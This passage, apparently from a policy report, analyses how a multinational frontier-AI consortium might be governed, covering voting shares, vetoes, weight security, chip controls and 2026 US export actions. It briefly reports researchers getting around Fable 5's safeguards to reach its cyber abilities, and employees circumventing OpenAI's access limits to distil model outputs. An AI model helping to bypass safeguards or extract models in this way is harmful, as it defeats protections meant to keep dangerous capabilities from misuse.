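| Founders and later buyers, if all the buyers are countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All shares | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

With 52 points, the United States has a two-thirds majority on its own as long as the voting shares total 78 points or fewer. The founders start with 67 points. If countries in good standing have no votes, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 remaining points before the United States needed an ally, and it might never need one if companies bought most of those points.

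Even if every share carried a vote, the nine founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough for a two-thirds majority. The other shareholders, with 33 per cent, could not block anything that all nine founders wanted, but the United States could seek their votes if a founder refused to support it.

MacAskill's main text also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of five of the other eight founders, regardless of how many shares carried votes, and any four of those eight could block a decision. The four chip-industry states could therefore block one together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

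The omission matters because the draft treaty counts amendments to itself as major decisions. If only founders' shares carried votes, the United States could lawfully rewrite the whole agreement by itself, including the rules on voting and data centres. It could also decide when to deploy a model and what limits to place on the model specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave. MacAskill wants those limits to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Without the founders' clause, the United States, which has the most to gain from such loyalty, could remove them alone. Intelsat's 1964 rules prevented the largest member from deciding alone by requiring a margin on top of its own votes.

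The clause lets the allies block decisions but not pass anything the United States opposes, because even with all the other shareholders they have at most 48 per cent of the votes. The American share would not fall automatically, as it did in Intelsat once votes were tied to use. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours fixed voting weights, partly because a country might otherwise gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner, but the draft has no rule for what happens if they fail.

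### An enrichment plant for AI

Neither Urenco nor Euratom has inspired an equally detailed plan. The nearest is Haydn Belfield's comparison of a shared AI project to a central enrichment plant that sends reactor fuel to power stations (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). The project would train a model and either offer it to all members through a central API or send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. An international agency would monitor the licensees to keep them from copying the weights or retraining the model for dangerous uses.

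Belfield expects the American government to make the project's decisions and its allies to be content with consultation, whereas Urenco shares power. He reached this view because he thought that consensus, one vote per country and votes weighted by funding each risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted. Allies could bargain before joining, object afterwards and leave if unhappy. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies bought into one of three tiers. A higher tier brought more technology, more chances to win subcontracts and earlier access to the aircraft. The AI data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies.

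Belfield ranked this allied project against a purely American one and one run by private companies. He put it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. He put it second for security, behind the American project, and last for feasibility. Several of these rankings depend on the allies having some influence. If they had no votes and only API access, they would rely on the host much as France's partners in Eurodif did.

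### From one laboratory to a ban

Both plans would put the United States in charge. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) instead proposed a single laboratory that the United States and China might champion together and that every country could join. Only this laboratory would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep their training runs below a suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about twenty times that amount to train GPT-4. MacAskill's threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, so his plan would leave much more work to companies.

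The laboratory would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, with its hardware isolated from the internet. Its scientists would sign agreements not to disclose their work or do similar work after leaving. They would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, redesign them to be more predictable, and move on to stronger ones only after proving them safe. The first products would be scientific results such as medical discoveries, which the laboratory could share with every member at almost no extra cost.

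Hausenloy and colleagues did not try to show that governments would accept their proposal. They recognised that a single laboratory might slow safety research, which benefits from a variety of approaches, and suggested a small network of laboratories as a less secure alternative. Because wide membership conflicts with secrecy, they would let every country join the moratorium but allow only a few scientists to do the most advanced research. A limit on compute would become less useful as better algorithms let developers do more with less, so the consortium would have to keep lowering it.

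Miotti's later work emphasized the restrictions more. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, combined the laboratory with a global cap on compute. By June 2026, Miotti was calling for a ban on AI far more capable than people in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar halt, which might last for decades.

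Such plans can still include a joint laboratory, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes as an incentive for states to sign a treaty. It could also provide a way out of a halt, with governments lifting some restrictions once a global project existed. But *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this condition might never be met. The project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and if it succeeded it could become powerful compared with any single signatory, so few governments would normally want to create it.

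### Coalitions without the United States

European proposals more often take CERN as their model. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a "CERN for AI" that would pursue several lines of research into trustworthy AI, with a budget of €35 billion over three years. Its *Building CERN for AI* recommends setting it up as a Joint Undertaking under EU law, much as Euratom did with JET. The money would come mainly from the EU, its member countries and private partners, with some income from licences and renting out computing capacity.

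The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on at most five campuses. The European Commission has launched a much smaller project, a contest that will support one proposal to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The contest does not create a jointly owned laboratory.

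Belfield doubts that CERN is a good model, because frontier AI is a strategic asset that any partner might steal, whereas physicists from rival countries can work together at CERN on research with little military use.

A larger coalition might include Canada, Japan and South Korea as well as European countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls such countries "bridge powers", meaning that they have substantial AI resources but cannot stay at the frontier alone. The paper, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote, cites Intelsat, CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus among its precedents. It warns that these countries could otherwise have to depend on American or Chinese models, or fall behind by avoiding them. It proposes a few shared research sites, contributions in money or in kind, and managers who can act quickly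 under the supervision of member states. It leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

The coalition would start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had computing capacity equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, nearly fourteen times as much as the other G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a coalition need not match American spending if it chooses its research well. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. They also argue that countries would save money by sharing training costs, which don't rise with the number of users.

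Whether the plan is affordable depends on how fast those costs rise. By extending past trends, Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. At their growth rate of 2.4 times a year, a run would cost about $38 billion in 2030. MacAskill expects about $1 trillion, roughly 26 times as much. The coalition might be able to pay the lower amount, but most of its likely members could not afford the higher one. Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about their cost estimates.

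Their case on talent is also weaker than it first appears. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, and it doesn't show how many of them would return. The plan also relies on members being able to keep buying American chips, although it is meant to reduce their dependence on the United States. Bengio nevertheless told The Logic that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that these countries are too late to catch up.

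Such a coalition could be useful even if it never trained a leading model. Belfield considers a project without the United States second best for the allies, but thinks the threat of one might persuade the Americans to include them. The threat is weaker because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence.

### Objections to a joint project

More members mean more people who could leak the weights or the methods behind them. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a British citizen, but replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence and military technology with its allies, and that an allied project could follow the same rules. Companies also set a low standard for comparison. In 2024, Belfield wrote that none of them met the third of five security levels defined by the research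 organisation RAND, so they could not reliably stop organised criminals, let alone states.

An allied project might therefore leak less than the companies do now, but more than a purely American one. Security measures such as intrusive vetting, windowless offices and limits on travel could drive researchers away and slow the work. MacAskill's plan to put half the computing capacity outside the United States would make an American takeover harder but give spies more sites to attack, a trade-off that Belfield's plan avoids. The Khan affair suggests that trust between governments would not be enough to prevent theft.

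MacAskill also worries that bureaucracy could make the project incompetent or slow, causing it to fall behind its rivals or lose control of its own AI. To avoid this, Forethought proposes giving the allies a say over only a few major decisions and letting the United States run everything else. This should prevent delays like those that held up ORGEL, but it does so by making the project less multinational, and the allies might find that the decisions they care about are not on the list. The main text and the draft treaty already differ on what the list includes, since only the draft treaty counts the choice of AI company as a major decision.

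A more basic objection is that a single project would concentrate too much power. Forethought takes seriously the possibility of the first AGI project becoming a de facto world government if AI began to improve itself very rapidly. It argues that several democracies would be less likely than one government or company to let this turn into a dictatorship. That is plausible if the alternative is a purely American project, as long as the allies have a real veto. It is less convincing if the alternative is regulated competition between companies, because anyone seeking control would then have to capture several organisations instead of one.

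MacAskill counts this among his main doubts. He has also become more hesitant about a joint project since he first drafted the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to make AI do what people intend.

A coalition of nine states would also exclude more than nine-tenths of the world's people. Forethought replies that the largest gain comes from moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people, an increase of eight orders of magnitude. Including all eight billion would add only one or two more. Counting in orders of magnitude makes the exclusion of most people look minor, although they too would have to live with the project's decisions. MacAskill admits that the arrangement is unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the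 only feasible way to give anyone besides the United States a say.

Excluding China from the founding group could provoke the race that a consortium is supposed to prevent. MacAskill proposes inviting China to buy shares later and offering it trade and access to models if it stops unauthorised frontier training. Belfield thinks that a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, but that an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one. The United States would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack if several governments knew what it was training. The project could also send China edited versions of its risk assessments.

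These measures might reduce Chinese fears, but the terms would still be poor for China. Even if China bought the entire 23 per cent and every country in good standing voted with it, it could not block a major decision that all the founders supported. China also has an alternative to joining, since Abecassis and colleagues estimate that it controls about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. MAGIC would address this objection by including China from the start, but the United States would then have to share its most sensitive technology with its main rival.

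## Which design features would work for frontier AI

Governments can pool only what they own or can command, and no government owns a frontier model or most of the chips that companies use to train one. Each feature of Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom also depended on conditions of its time, such as the American monopoly on rockets. Copying a feature makes sense only if the conditions it depended on also hold for AI.

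### Who controls frontier AI in late 2026

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in frontier AI, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). They and their suppliers have committed large sums to chips and data centres, and their investors expect a return. Governments that wanted the models would have to compensate those investors, lease capacity or take it by law. Intelsat's founders did not face this choice because COMSAT was not yet selling anything when they signed.

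Chinese models, many of which have open weights, have been about seven months behind American models on average since 2023. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, attributes the gap partly to the American advantage in computing capacity. It cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74 per cent of the world's capacity for advanced AI. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that China has about 15 per cent, which would leave about 11 per cent for everyone else.

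On 12 June 2026 the US government showed how much control it could exert without owning anything. The Commerce Department, using export controls in a way no government had before, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and on the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone.

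The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had disputed the danger throughout. It believed the government was reacting to a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this workaround had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

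Ten days before the June order, President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which the government could review new models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it.

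American allies cannot yet know what these powers mean for a joint project. The administration had not published the scheme's rules by October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a disputed claim that the June order came after Anthropic shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If the claim is true, the government objected to sharing with a firm in a country that Forethought's draft treaty would make a founding member.

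The administration has otherwise relied on voluntary promises. At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. In December the two sides set their first deadlines: the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and standards for controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

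Talks between the United States and China have also stopped well short of joint control. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety, but Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A safety channel needs no shared property, votes or budget. A consortium of allies would be narrower than global regulation, but it would still let foreign governments restrain American companies, which the administration has shown no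 wish to allow.

### Votes and deadlines when the lead may be growing

Intelsat's permanent rules tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites and limited the largest member to 40 per cent of the vote. The rules depended on use being hard to inflate and on the largest member expecting its share to fall.

If votes in an AI consortium were allocated by computing capacity, a similar cap would greatly reduce the leading country's share. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 93 per cent of the G7 countries' combined capacity, so a 40 per cent cap in a consortium of those seven countries would reduce its share of the vote by about 53 percentage points. Allocating votes by use of the models would probably give the United States a smaller share at the start, but members could raise their own shares by having software send requests all day. Charging for each request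 would discourage this, although a rich government might think the votes worth the price.

A leader's willingness to accept dilution depends on what it expects to get alone. Suppose AI would produce total gains of *A* without a consortium and *J* with one. The leader would receive a fraction *a* of the gains alone and a fraction *j* as a member. It gains by joining only if *jJ* is greater than *aA*, which means that

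*J / A > a / j*

Forethought's draft gives the United States 52 per cent of the shares, so its share of the gains if it joins, *j*, can be set at 0.52. If the United States expects its lead to shrink until it would receive 45 per cent of the gains by acting alone (*a* = 0.45), *a/j* is 0.87. Joining would then leave it better off even if a slow bureaucracy wasted 13 per cent of the total gains. If it expects to receive 80 per cent alone, *a/j* is 1.54, and the consortium would have to increase the total gains by more than half for joining to leave it better off.

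In 1964 both sides expected the American lead in satellites to narrow, so the United States was in the first position. Its position now is less clear. China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, but that average does not show whether it is catching up or falling behind. Even if the lag stays the same in months, the gap in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, can grow. Suppose the effective computing power behind the best models triples every year. A rival seven months behind then has a little over half as much as the leader. If AI speeds up research until effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the same lag leaves the rival with about a quarter.

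Forethought considers a much more extreme case, in which algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A developer seven months behind would then have algorithms more than 800 times less efficient than the leader's. A government that expected this would have little reason to give its partners votes in return for money, although it might still want their chips and their acceptance of the result.

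The June episode is weak evidence that American officials do not feel so secure. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain because comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Several news organisations also linked the reversal to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable, though the government gave no such explanation. If these accounts are right, the United States has a long lead over other rich democracies but a much shorter one over China, and it might share more with its allies to stay ahead.

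Interim terms with a set date for renegotiation favor whoever expects to be stronger by then. European governments accepted American control of Intelsat in 1964 because they expected to bargain from a better position later. If the American lead in AI is growing, the United States should welcome a later renegotiation, and its allies should try to settle their voting shares now, while the United States still needs something from them.

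Forethought's draft ties the renegotiation mainly to the arrival of AGI. This could be the worst time for the allies, since a country that already has AGI may no longer need their researchers or their money. The draft would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, whether AGI exists. A member that benefited from the interim terms would have a strong reason to dispute a finding that it does.

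The allies could protect themselves by agreeing in advance what happens if the talks fail. For example, the American share might fall by two percentage points a year after the deadline until the members adopted new terms. Intelsat's interim agreement instead continued unchanged, which favoured the United States. With an automatic reduction, delay would hurt the largest member, but the reduction would work only if that member still obeyed the votes.

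### Larger gains and military value

Forethought's argument that a larger prize makes agreement easier is persuasive for a country that would otherwise get almost nothing, but less so for the leader. If *A* and *J* both become ten times larger, *J/A* stays the same, so the leader's choice does not change.

The argument works for the leader only if extra wealth matters less to a country that is already very rich. The United States might be so wealthy with either 52 or 80 per cent of the gains that it would care more about avoiding a war, a theft or an interruption in its chip supply than about the larger share. It could then be better off accepting the smaller share in a consortium that reduced those risks.

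Military power is relative, so a state with 80 per cent of the world's military strength is much safer from its rivals than one with 52 per cent, however large the total becomes. The more a government thinks of AI as a weapon, the less a larger total makes up for a smaller share.

It is also hard to give partners the commercial part of frontier AI and keep the military part at home. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added for public use. The dispute in June began when researchers got around the safeguards and reached the underlying cyber abilities. Intelsat's members could separate commercial and military uses more easily because armed forces ran their own classified satellites. Even so, Forethought notes that American arms export rules made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from the military systems.

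Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries, or giving full technical access only to a few founders. Both would reduce the risk of leaks, but neither would settle what members could do with the models. According to HSF Kramer, the American government wants to use the AI it buys for all lawful purposes, including warfare. Some allies might insist on a pledge of peaceful use like Urenco's. The United States would then probably keep its own military project, as it kept its own enrichment technology, and the consortium would lose the monopoly Forethought wants it to have.

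American reliance on foreign suppliers is a better reason to expect an agreement. In March 2025 Forethought considered TSMC's chips and ASML's chipmaking machines irreplaceable. For Intelsat, the United States needed only ground stations abroad and other countries' consent to reserve radio frequencies for space. But partners with more leverage can hold out for better terms, so an agreement on AI might take longer than Intelsat's interim agreements, which were signed two years after the American satellite law of August 1962.

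Many of the allies' threats would become credible only if governments expected AGI soon. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to regard AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction for the United States would be sharing costs, which companies need less if they can raise money privately.

### What copying does to access and ownership

A hundred countries could use an Intelsat satellite without any of them gaining a copy of it. Model weights are harder to share safely, because any partner that holds them can copy them. Another article in Just Security points out that an adversary with the weights can run the model without its restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor.

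Copying also weakens the usual penalties for breaking an agreement. Intelsat could have cut off an expelled member's ground stations. An AI consortium could refuse an expelled member its next model, but could not take back a model the member had already copied. The member would still need enough chips to run its copy, so limiting its access to computing capacity would be the main remaining sanction.

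Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among nine founders addresses part of this problem by stopping any one government from opening the stored file alone. But once enough founders agree to use the model, computers have to assemble and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls those computers could copy them. Secure hardware could make copying difficult, but the members would then be relying on the hardware and its designers as well as the voting rule.

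Stolen weights may lose their value faster than Khan's centrifuge designs, which remained useful for decades. If Chinese developers publish a comparable model about seven months later, a thief's advantage lasts about that long. A consortium might therefore need extreme secrecy only for its newest models. This reasoning does not apply to a model with a dangerous new ability, since even brief misuse could do great harm. It also fails if the gap between the leader and open models grows.

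Black-box access lets consortium members use a model without receiving its weights. The same approach worked for enrichment because customers learn almost nothing about building a centrifuge from the uranium they receive. A model's answers reveal much more, because a developer can train another model on them, a method called distillation. According to a disclosure quoted by Just Security, employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose and got around OpenAI's access restrictions. A consortium member with generous API access could do the same openly.

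The consortium could limit the number of requests or watch for suspicious patterns, but strict limits would make access less useful to honest partners. Distillation also does not copy the whole model. It probably most helps a developer that already has strong models and plenty of chips, so the consortium would have more to fear from a large partner than from a small one.

Black-box access also depends on the host continuing to supply the service. Iran found in its dispute over Eurodif that a right to the product was worth little without the host's goodwill. The June order raised the same problem for AI users in close allies as well as rival countries. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government because its Canadian teams had lost access. The order also made no exception for British testers, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable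 5's safeguards before its release.

Treaty terms could reduce this risk. The United States and Urenco's governments agreed in 1992 on what each could do with centrifuge technology at a plant in New Mexico, and an AI treaty could similarly exempt members from export controls or require notice before a suspension. A partner that wanted more certainty could ask to hold a copy of the model in a data centre in its own country. That would protect its supply but would create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

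Legal title would add little to either arrangement. Euratom owns enriched uranium that others hold and use. An owner of copied weights would be in an even weaker position, because a court could order the return of one file without finding the others. Khawam (2026) makes the same point about publication in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, noting that developers lose all control of their models once they publish them.

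Title to chips is more promising, since inspectors can count chips and a host can guard them. But a chip's owner and its user may differ. The Next Web reports that the US government has spent the past year closing loopholes that let Chinese companies obtain chips and models through foreign subsidiaries. A common register would therefore have to record who rents computing time as well as who owns the machines. The Euratom Supply Agency's right to sign contracts suggests a stronger version, in which members would buy advanced chips only through a joint body. That body would know where new chips went and could refuse a sale before delivery.

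### Chips compared with rockets

A ban on frontier training outside the consortium would need a way to stop violators. Intelsat's consultation rule had no penalty of its own, but American control of rockets served as one for most of the 1970s. Control of chips could play a similar role, though the analogy is imperfect.

| | Rockets, 1964 to 1979 | AI chips and chipmaking machines, 2025 and 2026 |
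|---|---|---|
| Who controls the supply | The United States, for Western countries | Companies in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, among others |
| When users need it | For every new satellite | For new capacity; existing chips keep working |
| Whether outsiders can see the use | Yes, everyone can see a launch | Only partly; a data centre is visible but its computations are not |
| Alternatives | Soviet rockets, and Ariane from 1979 | Chinese chips, stockpiles, purchases through subsidiaries, published models |

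The supply of AI chips is highly concentrated, but no single government controls all of it. The United States, by contrast, could refuse to launch a satellite without asking another government. American companies design leading chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML. A consortium that included the United States and the Netherlands could withhold those machines from outsiders. It would also need cooperation from Taiwan, which Forethought's draft leaves out of the founding group.

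Chips also keep working after delivery, so cutting off the supply takes effect slowly. If the number of chips needed for a leading training run doubles every year, a country that has just enough when it is cut off will have half of what it needs after one year and an eighth after three. A ban would therefore constrain developers trying to keep up with the frontier more than those willing to stay a little behind it.

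The same calculation limits the allies' power over the United States. Forethought accepts that the United States could stop depending on its allies if it built its own chip industry or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. With about three-quarters of the world's capacity, it could also endure an interruption in chip supply longer than any of its partners could. The allies therefore have the most leverage while frontier AI still requires many more chips each year, and they would lose much of it if they waited until AGI was almost finished.

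American restrictions on chip sales to China are the best available test of the chokepoint. With these in place, China is about seven months behind the frontier, a lag that Just Security attributes partly to the difference in computing capacity. This suggests that controlling chips can slow a determined rival but not keep it far behind. China may have stayed close partly because its developers can copy the outputs of American models and use chips abroad.

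A seven-month lead could still be useful, since Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. But a six-month pause would leave rivals only about a month behind, and the consortium would have to rebuild its lead before it could safely pause again.

Controls also give their targets a reason to find other suppliers. The United States set restrictive launch terms in January 1971, and Europe flew its own rocket almost nine years later. China has been developing its own chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the November meeting did not resolve the differences over AI chips and export controls. A day later, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

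A ban would have to bind American companies too, and the powers the government used in June would not be enough. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so in theory Americans could have kept using the models. Export controls alone therefore could not stop an American company from training a model at home for American customers. The government would probably need an act of Congress.

Restricting the publication of weights also raises a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are protected speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech safeguards. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A limit on very large training runs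 may be easier to defend in court, because it restricts the use of computers before there are any weights to publish.

### Managers, vetoes and shared research

Hiring a company to manage the project for a fixed term fits AI better than most of the other features. Intelsat's members had no alternative to COMSAT in the 1960s, but an AI consortium could choose among three leading American companies and replace one that performed badly. A six-year contract like COMSAT's would cover many generations of models, so the members would probably want a much shorter one.

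These companies already sell frontier models, so a contractor would be building a competitor to its own products, and could improve those products with what it learned at the members' expense. The members could claim ownership of the weights and the training data, but the contractor's engineers would still remember their methods. The members would also need their own technical staff who report to their governments, whereas under the September accord each company hires its own auditors.

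Urenco's arrangement gives governments vetoes over a commercial company, so states could copy it without having to buy a frontier developer. The United States already reviews some models for up to 30 days before release. A committee of allied governments could examine the same models during that period and decide whether their weights could be sent abroad. Anthropic has accepted in principle that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it follows a fair and transparent process set by law.

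Urenco's founders had roughly comparable technologies, and each had something to gain from the others' consent. The United States, by contrast, does not need British or Dutch permission to release an American model. Its allies might more realistically ask for vetoes over weights and chips on their own territory, where they could enforce them.

The voting rule would also need to change. Urenco's governments must be unanimous to reverse an approval, and the same rule for AI would let one reluctant government keep a model in use after the others had found it dangerous. A committee could instead require unanimity to release weights and let any member suspend a model for a few weeks. The power to suspend would be easy to abuse or to use too hastily. In June, users lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because one government was concerned about a flaw that the developer considered minor.

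Joint research succeeded in Euratom when no member expected to sell the result soon. Frontier models don't meet this condition, because companies already compete to sell them. Work on testing models, securing weights and verifying agreements comes closer to meeting it, because most governments would benefit from good methods whoever discovered them. Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the American and British governments to test its safeguards. But this work depends on access to the newest models, so a joint institute would need a firmer right to that access than the British testers had in June.

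The table rates each feature for a consortium that includes the United States.

| Feature | Condition on which it depended | Fit with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes with a cap | A measure that members could not easily inflate, and a leader that expected its share to fall | Weak if votes follow computing capacity; better if the members negotiate fixed shares |
| Interim terms with a dated renegotiation | Partners that expected to be stronger on the date | Poor for allies if the American lead is growing, unless the treaty sets what happens when talks fail |
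| A company as manager for a fixed term | A capable company that the members could eventually replace | Good on choice of company; poor on conflicts of interest |
| Limits on outside ventures | A chokepoint that the consortium or its leader controlled | Partial; chips can delay outsiders, but several countries control the supply |
| Unanimous government vetoes above a commercial firm | A few governments that needed one another's consent | Good for weights and chips on members' own territory; weak for American models at home |
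| Black-box access | A product that did not reveal the technology, and a reliable host | Weak; outputs help rivals to train models, and the host can cut off access |
| Legal title to key inputs | Possession, or a right to approve contracts, in addition to title | Poor for weights; moderate for chips that members can count and guard |
| Joint research | Results that no member expected to sell soon | Poor for frontier models; good for testing, security and verification |
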